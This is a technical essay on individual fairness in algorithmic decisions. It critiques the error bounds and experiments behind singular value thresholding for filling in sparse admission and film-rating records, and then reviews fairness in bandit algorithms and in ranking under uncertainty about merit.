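| People | Attributes | Bound on squared error | *K*₂ by the corollary, √(*rm*/(*np̂*)) | *K*₂ by projection, √(*r*/*n*)/*p̂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.16 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
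| 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.016 | 7.1 | 0.05 |

Adding attributes alone lowers *K*₂ but doesn't change the error bound. Adding people reduces the error but raises the corollary's *K*₂ back to 7.1. According to Zhang and colleagues, everything improves as *n* grows, but the error falls only if *m* grows too, and *n* must then grow faster than *m* to keep *K*₂ down. The last column suggests this conflict comes from the proof, not from SVT.

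Most colleges have the opposite situation, with far more applicants than attributes. This swaps *m* and *n* in the error bound, which becomes √(*r*/(*np*)). If an application has 20 attributes, half of them filled in, and there are two hidden dimensions, the bound is 0.45 however many people apply. For comparison, guessing zero for every attribute gives an error of 0.33 when attributes are evenly spread between −1 and 1. More applicants help a college learn how attributes are related, but it still has to estimate each applicant's position from about ten observed values.

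The MovieLens users average about 160 ratings each, so the same formula with ten hidden dimensions gives 0.25. A film service can therefore estimate missing data better than a college can, at least for users who rate a lot.

### Does the slack disappear?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest row error goes to zero because, they say, the mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/(*mn*). Their bound does not show this, because it is √(*r*/(*mp*)), which is much larger than 1/(*mn*). In the first row of the table, the bound is 0.16 and 1/(*mn*) is 0.00000025. The conclusion would follow if the premise were true, since the mean squared error times *mn* is the total squared error over the whole matrix, which no single row can exceed. The published version repeats the claim.

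A sharper error bound doesn't solve the problem. *Matrix completion by singular value thresholding* (Klopp, 2015) studies a method that fills the blanks with its current guess, thresholds the singular values, and repeats. Its mean squared error is of order *r*/(*mp*) for *n* ≥ *m*, without the square root, so the first row would have 0.025 instead of 0.16. The method also works when entries have unequal chances of being measured, as long as none is too small. Klopp says that one-step methods, such as Chatterjee's, perform poorly in practice.

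Klopp also proves that if readings contain normally distributed noise with variance σ², and σ is at most 1, no method can guarantee an error below the order of *r*σ²/(*mp*). Multiplying by *n* gives the average squared error of a row, which is at least of order *r*σ²/*p* when *n* ≥ *m*. This doesn't go to zero as the data grow. Intuitively, even a college that knew exactly how each attribute depends on the hidden dimensions would have to estimate *r* numbers for each applicant from noisy readings. More attributes make those estimates more precise, but the remaining error affects more entries of the row, and the two effects cancel.

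The slack does shrink relative to the distances between people. With five hidden dimensions, a density of 0.1 and as many people as attributes, Klopp's upper rate gives a typical row error of √50, or about 7, at any size. Two unrelated people are about 37 apart when there are 2,000 attributes and 365 apart when there are 200,000. The slack, measured as a distance, is twice the row error, so it falls from 39% of the distance between two unrelated people to 4%.

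Whether this is good enough depends on how the college uses the estimates. If the chance of admission is (1 + *x*)/2 and *x* is the average over all attributes, *K*₁ shrinks as attributes are added, and the slack in the chance falls from 0.16 to 0.016. If *x* is the mathematics estimate alone, *K*₁ is 0.5 and the slack is 7, which does not constrain the decisions because two chances cannot differ by more than 1.

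For such a rule, the college needs a bound on the error in each entry. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) proves one for a related estimate that keeps the largest singular components, provided the matrix is low-rank and incoherent. Theorem 4.3 also applies when error is measured entry by entry, and the slack for the mathematics rule is then the largest error in any entry.

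### The worst-estimated person

All the slack figures above use the average row, but Theorem 4.3 requires the worst row, and the two can differ greatly. In a pool of 2,000 applicants, one whose every attribute is off by 0.5 adds only 0.000125 to the mean squared error.

SVT produces such rows predictably. Each estimate is a projection of the person's own file, so someone with an empty file gets an estimate of zero on everything, and someone with half the usual number of readings gets estimates roughly half as far from zero as they should be. This is what happened to Ana and Ben. If poorer students have emptier files, SVT pulls the strongest of them towards the middle of the scale, and this can happen even when its average accuracy is excellent.

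Mehrotra, Vu and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Improved Guarantees for Heterogeneous Treatment-Effect Estimation via Matrix Completion*, where they want to know how a medical treatment affects each patient, not just the average patient. Their method divides each row by its share of filled entries before thresholding. In the pool of four, this doubles Ana's and Ben's readings and leaves Ines's and Jonas's unchanged. The first component then equals 0.8 everywhere, so keeping only this component recovers all four applicants exactly.

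For fixed rank and density and *n* ≥ *m*, their theorem gives a typical error per entry in the worst row of order 1/√*m*, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the hidden dimensions are strong enough to stand out from the noise and that no person or attribute dominates them. The chance of being measured may differ between people, but if it varies within a person's row, it adds error.

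This is the best available repair of the argument for the true-attribute guarantee, but it describes rates of improvement and doesn't give a usable number for a real pool. For 2,000 people and 2,000 attributes at rank 5 and density 0.1, the full formula gives a value over 5,000 when its unknown constant is set to 1, even though no error needs to exceed 2. The error in the worst row, measured as an ordinary distance, also doesn't vanish.

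Row scaling, however, can violate the observed-data guarantee. Suppose another applicant, Karl, has a complete file with 0.8 in mathematics and science and 0 in writing and speaking. With blanks counted as zeros, Karl's file is identical to Ben's, so the guarantee requires that both have the same chance. Plain SVT meets this requirement. Row scaling doubles Ben's readings but not Karl's. This is right, since Ben is the better student, but it violates the guarantee for every *L*. To use row scaling and still satisfy the guarantee, the college would have to adopt a metric that distinguishes a blank from a zero and accept the drawbacks of such metrics.

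Without noise, the slack can disappear. Hariri (2026), in *Optimal Matrix Completion*, looks for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that agrees with every recorded entry. If entries go missing at random and the density is at least a constant times μ*r* log(*m* + *n*)/min(*m*, *n*), where μ measures incoherence, this matrix is almost certainly the true one. The college could then satisfy the true-attribute guarantee exactly without treating everybody the same, because the low rank rules out all other profiles that could have produced the files. For square matrices, Hariri also shows that no method can succeed at a lower order of density.

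The constant in the proof is 2<sup>38</sup>, about 275 billion, so here too the theorem describes how the requirement grows, not how many readings a college needs. Test scores are also noisy.

### What the accuracy claim covers

Zhang and colleagues say that SVT "does not impose a fairness-performance trade-off" under the stated conditions. The error bound supports the narrower claim that *Â* is close to *A* on average when the pool is large enough, so a smooth rule *h* will decide for most people nearly as it would with perfect information. It doesn't show how this compares with what *h* could achieve on the original records, and some algorithms make good use of information that SVT discards, such as which entries are blank.

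They add that one cannot do much better than Chatterjee's method, because its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible. That holds over all matrices with a given nuclear norm. For low-rank matrices, the case that matters here, Chatterjee says the bound is probably not optimal, and Klopp's rate is faster.

A calculation with the earlier twins and strangers shows more clearly what SVT gains and loses. Suppose the data have 2,000 attributes, a density of 0.1, a noise variance of 0.1 and five hidden dimensions, and the components SVT keeps match those dimensions perfectly.

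| | Twins | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0 | 37 |
| Distance between zero-filled records | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Distance between records divided by the density | 126 | 132 |
| Distance between SVT estimates | 6.3 | 37 |

The estimates clearly distinguish people with matching true attributes from people with different ones, which the records hardly do. Most of the difference between two sparse records comes from noise and gaps that don't fit the patterns the projection keeps, so the projection discards it. This is a big improvement for the true-attribute guarantee.

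Whether SVT helps the observed-data guarantee depends on the baseline. Compared with records divided by the density, SVT reduces both the distance between twins and the distance between strangers. Compared with the zero-filled records that *h* would otherwise use, it halves the distance between twins but nearly triples the distance between strangers, so the Lipschitz constant has to rise. Some increase is unavoidable because twins and strangers are almost equally far apart in the records. A rule that treats strangers very differently must therefore break any strict limit based on those distances, however it processes the data.

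### When the threshold removes everything

A threshold higher than every singular value is enough to get a perfect *K*₂ of 0, because SVT then keeps no components and the estimate is zero for everybody. The college in the example would give every applicant a chance of 0.5. The corollary's bound also improves steadily as τ rises, and it doesn't indicate when no information is left.

At the recommended threshold, Chatterjee's method would have removed both components for the four applicants, because the threshold is at least 2√3 = 3.46 and the largest singular value is 2.53. In larger pools, if the hidden dimensions are equally strong and attributes are evenly spread between −1 and 1, each dimension contributes a singular value of roughly *p*√(*mn*/(3*r*)). This exceeds 2√(*np*) only if *mp*, the average number of people with a reading for each attribute, is more than 12*r*. With five dimensions,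 that means more than 60 people. A pool of 2,000 people and 2,000 attributes meets this condition at a density of 0.1, with 200 readings per attribute, but not at 0.02, with 40.

Removing noise in such a case may be sensible, since any pattern that weak is hard to tell from chance. But *K*₂ is then low because no distinctions between people remain, and the mean squared error is as large as the average squared attribute, 0.33. Milder cases are probably more common and harder to notice. For example, if SVT keeps the component for general academic ability but drops a weaker one for artistic talent, it treats two applicants who differ only in artistic talent alike.

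A college would therefore want to know how large the error in its estimates is before relying on them. Chatterjee proves that, without assumptions about *A*, no procedure can reliably determine from the observed entries whether the mean squared error of SVT is small. The same holds for any other estimator that does more than return the data. The college could simulate new records from *Â* and see how well SVT recovers it, but this test works only if *Â* was accurate to begin with. To check the slack, the college needs new information, which it could get by giving a random sample of applicants longer tests on the attributes that their files lack.

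## What the experiments on matrix estimation show

Zhang and colleagues tested SVT in three simulations and on one set of real film ratings. In the simulations, they generated everyone's true attributes, so they could measure both guarantees directly.

### The main simulation

The experiments use 200 simulated people with 800 attributes each, in ten clusters of similar people. Each cluster has a centre whose values are drawn at random between −1 and 1, and its members deviate from the centre by independent random amounts. Two people from the same cluster are typically about 8 apart, and two from different clusters about 24.

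To produce the records, they measured each attribute with a probability of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and added noise, which I take to have a variance of 0.1. They then set readings above 1 to 1 and readings below −1 to −1. Someone with a true value of 1 therefore gets an average reading of 0.87, so the errors don't quite average zero, although the theory assumes they do.

A neural network filled in the table by predicting each entry from the person's row and the attribute's column. One version used the observed records, with zeros for blanks, and the other used the output of SVT. A person's outcome was the list of all 800 predictions for them, and the gap between two people's outcomes was the Euclidean distance between their lists.

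Zhang and colleagues divided this gap by the distance between the two people and averaged the result over all pairs. The observed-data score uses the sum of the absolute differences between the records as the distance, while the true-attribute score uses the ordinary distance between the true attributes. They treated a lower score as fairer. The error in the table is the mean squared error on entries missing from the records.

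| | Density 0.05 | Density 0.1 | Density 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without SVT | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Error with SVT | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Observed-data score without SVT | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Observed-data score with SVT | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| True-attribute score without SVT | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| True-attribute score with SVT | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| *K*₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

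They conclude that SVT makes the network much fairer with respect to the records and slightly less fair with respect to the true attributes, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Given how the data were made, predicting zero for everything would give an error of about 0.35, and predicting the exact centre of each person's cluster would give about 0.04. At a density of 0.05, the network with SVT did no better than predicting zero, and the network without SVT did only slightly better. The finding that SVT barely reduced accuracy therefore means little at this density, because the network was barely accurate without it. At a density of 0.2, both networks clearly did better than predicting zero.

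### Uneven gaps and shorter records

In a second simulation, each attribute's probability of being measured depended on the cluster. For example, one cluster might usually have mathematics on file, and another writing. The results were similar. At a density of 0.05, SVT lowered the observed-data score from 0.24 to 0.02 and raised the error from 0.31 to 0.33. At a density of 0.4, the error was 0.14 with or without SVT, but SVT improved the true-attribute score from 0.75 to 0.73, which it did in no other setting in any of the simulations.

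Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that SVT still performs well when some attributes are more likely to be measured than others. But every cluster had the same expected number of readings per person, so the simulation leaves out the case that matters most in admissions, where poorer students have less information on file.

A third simulation varied the number of attributes, with 500 people in 20 clusters and a density of 0.2:

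| Attributes | Error without / with SVT | Observed-data score without / with | True-attribute score without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 0.51 / 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

With 25 attributes, each record holds about five readings, and neither version does better than guessing zero. SVT also worsens the true-attribute score most in this setting. A college file with about two dozen entries is closer to this setting than to the main simulation.

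Zhang and colleagues say that the settings with 25 and 100 attributes lie outside the regime where their theory predicts good results, and they infer that the benefits extend beyond it. But under their published formula, the border for these settings is 20 × 500 × 0.2 = 2,000 attributes, so all four lie outside. Under the preprint's formula, the border is 50,000. The main simulation, with 800 attributes, is inside the regime under the published formula and far outside it under the preprint's.

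### How much the true-attribute guarantee allows

The slack in the theorem on true attributes is twice the largest row error, multiplied by *K*₁. The published results don't include SVT's own error, but the network's error with SVT can stand in for it. This gives a typical row error of √(800 × 0.35), or about 17, at a density of 0.05. For an algorithm that returns the filled-in rows unchanged, *K*₁ is 1 and the slack is about 33.

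That slack is larger than the typical distance between people from different clusters, so the theorem would allow two people with identical attributes to receive predictions that far apart. At a density of 0.2, the slack is still about 19, so two members of the same cluster who are about 8 apart could get predictions 27 apart. These figures use the error for the average row, but the theorem's bound depends on the error for the worst row.

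The measured true-attribute scores are all below 1, so the network did much better than this on average. But the theorem doesn't explain why, since it also allows far worse results.

### A check on the observed-data scores

The large improvement in the observed-data score is the main experimental evidence for SVT, and it is hard to reconcile with the other results.

Both scores divide the same gaps between outcomes by a distance. SVT can change the gaps but not the distances, because the original records and the true attributes stay the same. Without SVT at a density of 0.05, the observed-data score is 0.23, about half the true-attribute score of 0.45. With SVT, the true-attribute score is 0.49, so one would expect an observed-data score of about 0.25, but the published figure is 0.02.

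The two scores don't have to move exactly together, because SVT could shrink the gaps for some pairs and widen them for others. But at a density of 0.05, the differences between two records sum to about 42, so the observed-data score should be between about 0.2 and 0.57 times the true-attribute score. The lower ratio (8/42) applies if all the gaps are within clusters, and the higher (24/42) if they are all between clusters. That puts the observed-data score with SVT at about 0.1 or more, at least four times the published figure.

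The table below repeats this calculation for the other settings. The "expected" column takes the ratio between the two scores without SVT and applies it to the true-attribute score with SVT.

| Setting | Without SVT | With SVT, published | With SVT, expected | With SVT, if distances came from filled-in rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, density 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Main, density 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
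| Main, density 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Uneven gaps, density 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 attributes, density 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 100 attributes, density 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 400 attributes, density 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If the expected scores are right, SVT did nothing for the observed-data guarantee in most settings and made it worse with short records.

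The published score is a smaller fraction of the expected one at lower densities: about 8% at a density of 0.05, about 11% at 0.1, between 23% and 29% at 0.2, and about half at 0.4. This suggests a problem of scale. SVT fills the blanks and divides by the density, so its rows are much further apart than the original records. If the program measured distances between the rows the network received, it would have used distances between the original records for one version and the much larger distances between filled-in rows for the other.

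The last column gives the score this idea predicts, assuming that the filled-in rows are about as far apart as the true attributes. The predicted score is within 0.01 of the published one in every setting. This good fit doesn't prove the idea, and the assumption is doubtful at the lowest density, where the estimates are poor.

The published values of *K*₂ also look too small. The largest entry of a matrix can't be smaller than its root-mean-square entry. Applied to the definition of *K*₂, with the division by density that Zhang and colleagues describe, this gives

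$$K_2\ge\sqrt{\frac{s}{n\hat p}}$$

whenever SVT keeps at least one component. Here *s* is the average squared reading, about 0.39 in these simulations. At a density of 0.05, *K*₂ must therefore be at least 0.10, but the published value is 0.01. With 25 attributes, it must be at least 0.28, and the published value is 0.21. Leaving out the division by density would lower the minimum enough to allow both values.

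Zhang and colleagues say they followed Chatterjee's threshold, which comes to about 12 at a density of 0.05. The largest singular value of records made this way should be only about 6, so SVT would remove everything and give the network a table of zeros. Both fairness scores would then be close to 0. Since the true-attribute score was 0.49, the program probably differed from its description.

These points rest on the published description, and the code might resolve them. But neither the conference page nor the preprint's page links to any code or correction, and the preprint's last listed revision is from 3 August 2023. Until someone reruns the simulations, the drop from 0.23 to 0.02 is weak evidence that SVT helps.

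### Why a low score can mean a bad prediction

The true-attribute scores have a different problem, unrelated to possible errors in the program. Without SVT, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.81 as the density increases from 0.05 to 0.2. If the score is read as a measure of fairness, this rise would mean that the network treats people less fairly when it has more data about them.

The network's score rises because its predictions improve. A network that predicts the same thing for everybody scores 0, and one that predicts every attribute perfectly scores 1, because the gap between two people's predictions then equals the distance between them. Predictions based only on each person's cluster and its centre would score about 0.85 in the main simulation. As the network learns to tell the clusters apart, its score rises from near 0 towards 0.85.

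Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly higher scores with SVT to its estimation error. They may be right, but the score can't confirm this, because it can rise when errors give similar people different predictions or when accurate predictions differ for people who are different.

The average also hides the worst cases. If 1% of pairs had a ratio of 10 and the rest had a ratio of 0.4, the average would be 0.50, about the same as the network's score with SVT at the lowest density.

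Measures built for recommendation can give good scores to bad predictions in the same way. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called Pairwise User unFairness. It multiplies the similarity of two users by the difference in quality between their recommendations, then averages over all pairs. The score is high when similar users get recommendations of very different quality.

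In one test, Rampisela and colleagues started with relevant recommendations for everyone and replaced them with irrelevant ones for another 10% of users at a time. Measured unfairness rose until about half the users had irrelevant recommendations, then fell. When everyone's recommendations were irrelevant, the system counted as perfectly fair. The researchers intended this, since users can be treated equally and still badly, but it means the score needs to be read alongside a measure of recommendation quality.

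The pattern also appears with real recommenders. An experiment on a dataset of 20 million film ratings ranked seven recommenders by precision, the share of the top ten recommendations that were relevant to the user. The version of the fairness score based on precision and cosine similarity ranked them in exactly the opposite order, so a service that chose a recommender by this score alone would have picked the least precise one.

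### The test on real film ratings

Zhang and colleagues also used MovieLens 1M, which is older and smaller than the dataset with 32 million ratings. It has about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 users, so about 4% of the table is full. They used a nearest-neighbour method instead of a neural network. It predicts a user's ratings by taking a weighted average of those given by the ten most similar users. They chose it partly because this averaging already makes similar users' predictions more alike, so any further improvement from SVT would be notable.

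For random pairs of users, the experiments measured the distance between their predicted ratings divided by the distance between their records. These ratios were generally lower with SVT. The results are shown in a chart of how often each ratio occurs, without a table of averages or errors.

This result is weak evidence for several reasons. If the same program calculated the ratios, they may have the same problem with distances as the simulations. The theory assumes at least as many attributes as people when it combines fairness with accuracy, but these data have more users than films. Chatterjee's threshold depends on the larger side of the table, here the number of users, but Zhang and colleagues give a formula that uses the number of films, which makes the threshold about 19% lower.

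The experiments also handle missing ratings oddly. They rescale the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and then fill the blanks with zeros, so a film that a user never rated looks like one the user hated.

The main limitation is that nobody knows the users' true tastes. Zhang and colleagues say they can't evaluate accuracy for this reason, and they report no true-attribute score. They could still have hidden some known ratings and checked the predictions against them, which would at least have shown whether the lower ratios came with worse recommendations.

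### Coarser records can also look fairer

If a fairness score improves when predictions become more uniform, deliberately degrading the data should improve it too. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test by studying anonymization, which makes records less precise to protect privacy. One method, *k*-anonymity, replaces exact values with broader categories, such as age bands, or removes records until everyone left shares their combination of values with at least *k* − 1 others.

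The experiments used classifiers trained on original and anonymized versions of three datasets, two about income and one about criminal risk scores, and each experiment was repeated 40 times. The test records were also anonymized, so the fairness scores measure how consistently a classifier treats people who look alike in the anonymized data, rather than people with similar true attributes.

Anonymization generally reduced the average difference in predictions between similar people. On a standard income dataset, this difference was close to zero from *k* = 10 upwards, but accuracy and group fairness fell. At *k* = 100, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was almost 0.68, compared with 0.38 before anonymization.

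Some scores improved under *k*-anonymity, but the largest ratio of prediction gap to distance, measured among each person's 100 nearest neighbours, often got worse for *k* between 2 and 50. Allowing the method to delete more records also made the individual scores worse, which Arcolezi and colleagues attribute to the loss of similar people to compare with. The paper is inconsistent about the average difference, saying in one place that it generally worsened on one of the income datasets and in another that it improved on all three.

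Whether degraded data raise fairness scores depends on the type of damage. Merging different people into the same category tends to improve average scores, while deleting people's records can worsen them. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that the improvements come mainly from making records more alike and may not be genuine, and recommend checking individual cases. The same caution applies to SVT, which also makes rows more alike when it drops components.

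### A better test

A new simulation could avoid most of these problems by giving everybody a twin with a separate record. The gap between twins' outcomes would then measure the failure of the true-attribute guarantee directly, without dividing by a distance. Reporting it next to the gap between strangers would make it easy to tell a fair method from an uninformative one. A constant rule gives 0 for both gaps, while perfect predictions in the main simulation would give 0 for twins and about 24 for strangers.

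Researchers testing the observed-data guarantee should use the distances between the original records for both versions and publish their code. They should also report the largest ratio, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* does, and the worst 1% of pairs, which is more stable.

A score for each person would show whom the errors affect. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* compares each person's prediction with the typical prediction among comparable people. It proves that limiting the gaps between neighbours also limits this score, though a good score doesn't guarantee that every gap is small. These scores would let researchers check whether people with emptier records fare worse, if the simulation includes groups whose records differ in density. Researchers should also report SVT's own error for each row and try the version that scales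 each row by its share of filled entries.

Some uncertainty will remain even then. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) derives confidence intervals and tests for an average measure of unfairness, so that an auditor can limit the risk of wrongly declaring a fair model unfair. Zhang and colleagues give error bars over ten simulated datasets, but these show only how much the scores vary between runs. They would not reveal a mistake in the distances, because it would affect every run alike.

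A researcher could also create twins from real ratings by randomly splitting a MovieLens user's 200 ratings into two records of 100 and treating these as two subscribers. Their taste is the same by construction, so any difference between their recommendations comes from the records. Making one record much shorter than the other would then show how sparse data affect the recommendations. This wouldn't capture how users choose which films to rate, and it works only for people who rate a lot, but it would test the true-attribute guarantee on real people without needing to know their true tastes.

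## Decisions that reflect uncertainty about merit

Singular value thresholding gives a college a single estimate of each attribute, and the college then decides as if that estimate were correct. If two applicants' estimates are 0.71 and 0.70, a ranking puts the first ahead, even when each estimate could easily be off by 0.3. Other methods keep true merit as the standard but also account for how much the decision-maker knows about it.

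### Never favouring a worse candidate

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, study decision-makers who learn about merit by choosing people and seeing how they do. They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which somebody repeatedly picks one of *k* options and sees a noisy payoff for that option only. An option's merit is its average payoff, μ. Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the algorithm picks option *i* in a given round. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair:

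$$q_i>q_j\quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_i>\mu_j$$

Equally good options must therefore have equal chances of being picked throughout, so the rule meets the true-attribute guarantee for equals with high probability. The rule compares options by merit, so nobody has to design a similarity metric. However, once there is enough data to establish with high confidence that one option is slightly better, the algorithm may pick that option every time.

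Suppose a translation agency sends each job to one of three freelancers, Lena, Milo and Nora, and clients rate the work from 0 to 1. Their true average ratings are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.45, but the agency doesn't know this. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Put a confidence interval around each translator's average rating so far. In round *t*, for somebody with *n* ratings, it extends √(ln((π(*t* + 1))²/3δ)/(2*n*)) in each direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, intervals of this width contain all the true averages in all rounds.
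2. Link any two translators whose intervals overlap, since either of them could be the better one.
3. Find the translator whose interval reaches highest, and everybody connected to that person through a chain of links.
4. Choose among these people with equal chances, and drop everybody else for good.

The table shows what happens at δ = 0.01 if the average ratings match the true values.

| Jobs so far | Lena | Milo | Nora | Chance of the next job |
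|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.51–1 | 0.36–0.94 | 0.16–0.74 | ⅓ each |
| 1,500 | 0.66–0.94 | 0.51–0.79 | 0.31–0.59 | ⅓ each |
| 4,500 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.35–0.55 | ½ for Lena, ½ for Milo |
| 5,500 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.35–0.55 | 1 for Lena |

After 1,500 jobs, the agency can be confident that Lena is better than Nora, but it still has to treat them alike. Milo might be as good as Lena, and Nora might be as good as Milo, so all three need equal chances. Nora stays in until about job 3,300, when her interval separates from Milo's. An agency that cared only about good translations could have dropped her after about 960 jobs, when her interval first fell below Lena's.

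### The price of waiting

Regret is the total payoff an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. In the example, the agency loses about 690 rating points before it settles on Lena. In general, if δ is below 1/√*T*, Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret over *T* rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{k^3\,T\,\ln\frac{Tk}{\delta}}$$

With *k* options, the average loss per round becomes small only after well over *k*³ rounds. Without the fairness condition, known algorithms need a number of rounds proportional to *k*. Ignoring constants, ten options take about 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and a hundred take a million instead of 100.

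No fair algorithm can avoid the cubic growth. The proof uses options whose possible merits are spaced 1/(3*k*) apart. Each option's merit is one of two neighbouring values, so any option has a one-in-four chance of being exactly as good as the next one up. Telling two neighbouring values apart takes about *k*² observations of an option. Until then a fair algorithm must choose uniformly among all *k* options, so it needs about *k*³ rounds.

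When the algorithm also has a file on each candidate and merit is a weighted sum of the features in it, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. It can grow exponentially if merit depends on an unknown combination of conditions, such as when borrowers repay only if they have a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

A recent successor, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), gives a more encouraging result for platforms that make many decisions about the same few options. Zhang and Wang consider a short-video platform that chooses which creator to show each viewer. They require the same kind of fairness for every possible viewer at once, including types who rarely appear. When merit is linear in the viewer's features, this requirement raises the best achievable regret from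 order log *T* to order log² *T*, a factor of about 14 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

They also find that somebody who manipulates a small total amount of feedback, for example with fake engagement, can cause unfair decisions in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of the regret. When two creators are almost equally good, showing one far more often barely affects the platform's results, so a platform that monitors only its results won't notice the unfairness.

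Both papers rely on repeated feedback, which a college mostly lacks. It decides about each applicant once and never learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it has only one noisy score per applicant, the confidence intervals will usually overlap all the way through the pool, and the rule becomes a lottery with equal odds.

### Chances that match the evidence

A lottery with equal odds ignores weak evidence. Somebody who scored 0.9 is probably better than somebody who scored 0.4, even if the test is too noisy to prove it. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, therefore let the chances depend on the strength of the evidence. Their axiom says that, for any two people *A* and *B*, if the evidence gives a probability of at least ρ that *A* is at least as good as *B*, a fair rule must treat *A* at least as well as *B* with probability at least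 ρ.

The probabilities come from the merit posterior, the distribution over everybody's true merit given the observed records. Suppose two applicants compete for one place, the college knows only their test scores, and test errors are normally distributed with a variance of 0.1. If the scores are 0.71 and 0.70, the first applicant is better with probability 0.51 and should get the place with that probability. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the probability is 0.87.

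For larger pools, Singh and colleagues call a way of ranking φ-fair if, for every person *x* and every *k*,

$$\Pr(x\text{ is ranked in the top }k)\;\ge\;\phi\cdot\Pr(x\text{ is among the }k\text{ best})$$

The left side refers to the lottery over rankings and the right side to the posterior. At φ = 1 the ranking is fully fair, and at φ = 0 there is no restriction. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a simple way to reach φ = 1. The college draws one possible merit value for each person from the posterior and ranks people by these values.

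This works well for Ana and Ben, the equally strong applicants whose files don't overlap. If the college's model treats the four subjects alike, two readings of 0.8 are equally good evidence whichever subjects they come from, so Ana and Ben have equal chances. Cleo, the weaker applicant whose file matches Ben's, also gets the same chance.

Applicants of equal ability don't always get equal chances, because the posterior also depends on how much the college knows about each of them. Suppose an applicant needs a merit of about 0.8 to be among the best in a large pool. The table gives the probability of reaching that level for normal posteriors with different means and standard deviations.

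| Posterior mean | Full file (standard deviation 0.1) | Sparse file (standard deviation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.16 |

A sparse file, like a noisier test, hurts people whose evidence looks strong and helps those whose evidence looks weak. φ-fairness doesn't prevent this because it only requires each person's chances to match the evidence.

Singh and colleagues' definition also uses merit only to rank people. If the college knew for certain that one applicant's merit was 0.51 and another's was 0.50, a fully fair rule would always have to give the place to the first applicant. Individual fairness in Dwork and colleagues' sense would forbid this for any *L* below 100. Singh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a rule is unfair only when it treats somebody with more merit worse than somebody with less.

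### Buying fairness at the lowest price

A decision-maker who only wants the highest expected merit ranks people by their posterior means. One way to compromise is to use posterior sampling with probability φ and this ranking otherwise, which guarantees φ-fairness. A linear program can do better. Its unknowns are the chances *p*<sub>x,r</sub> that person *x* is ranked in position *r*. If *w*<sub>r</sub> is the value of position *r* to the decision-maker and *v*<sub>x</sub> is the merit of *x*, the program is

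$$\max_p\ \sum_{x,r}p_{x,r}\,w_r\,\mathbb E[v_x]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{r\le k}p_{x,r}\ge\phi\,\Pr(x\text{ is among the }k\text{ best})\quad\text{for all }x,k$$

Each person's chances must sum to 1, and so must each position's. A standard method then turns the table of chances into a lottery over complete rankings. Singh and colleagues say this is feasible for several hundred people, which is too few for most colleges. Posterior sampling needs only random draws and a sort, so it can handle much larger pools.

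In their example with three people, Omar is known to have a merit of 1, while Pia and Rosa each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal probability (the names are added here). The decision-maker values the first two positions equally and the third not at all, and random draws break ties in merit. The probabilities of being among the best are then:

| | Best | Among the two best |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 14/24 | 22/24 |
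| Pia | 5/24 | 13/24 |
| Rosa | 5/24 | 13/24 |

Any rule that always puts Omar in the top two achieves the highest possible expected merit, 1.5. If the decision-maker picks at random among the four rankings that do this, Omar comes first with probability 12/24, although he is the best with probability 14/24. The ratio of these probabilities, 6/7, is the lowest for any person and position, so the rule is 6/7-fair without lowering expected merit.

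Ranking Omar first slightly more often raises φ to 12/13, still without lowering expected merit. For φ above 12/13, Pia and Rosa must each have more than a one-half chance of a top-two position, so Omar must sometimes drop to third. At φ = 1, expected merit is 1.46. Mixing the two simple rules with φ = 6/7 also gives 1.46 to two decimals, because mixing loses some merit even when the same φ can be reached without losing any.

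### Trials with films and conference papers

In their main experiment on film ratings, Singh and colleagues studied fairness to the films, not the viewers. They defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users. They used a random tenth of the ratings in a small MovieLens dataset to form a posterior for each film, then ranked random sets of 40 films from the same genre. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which gives more credit for good films near the top of the list and equals 1 for the best possible order.

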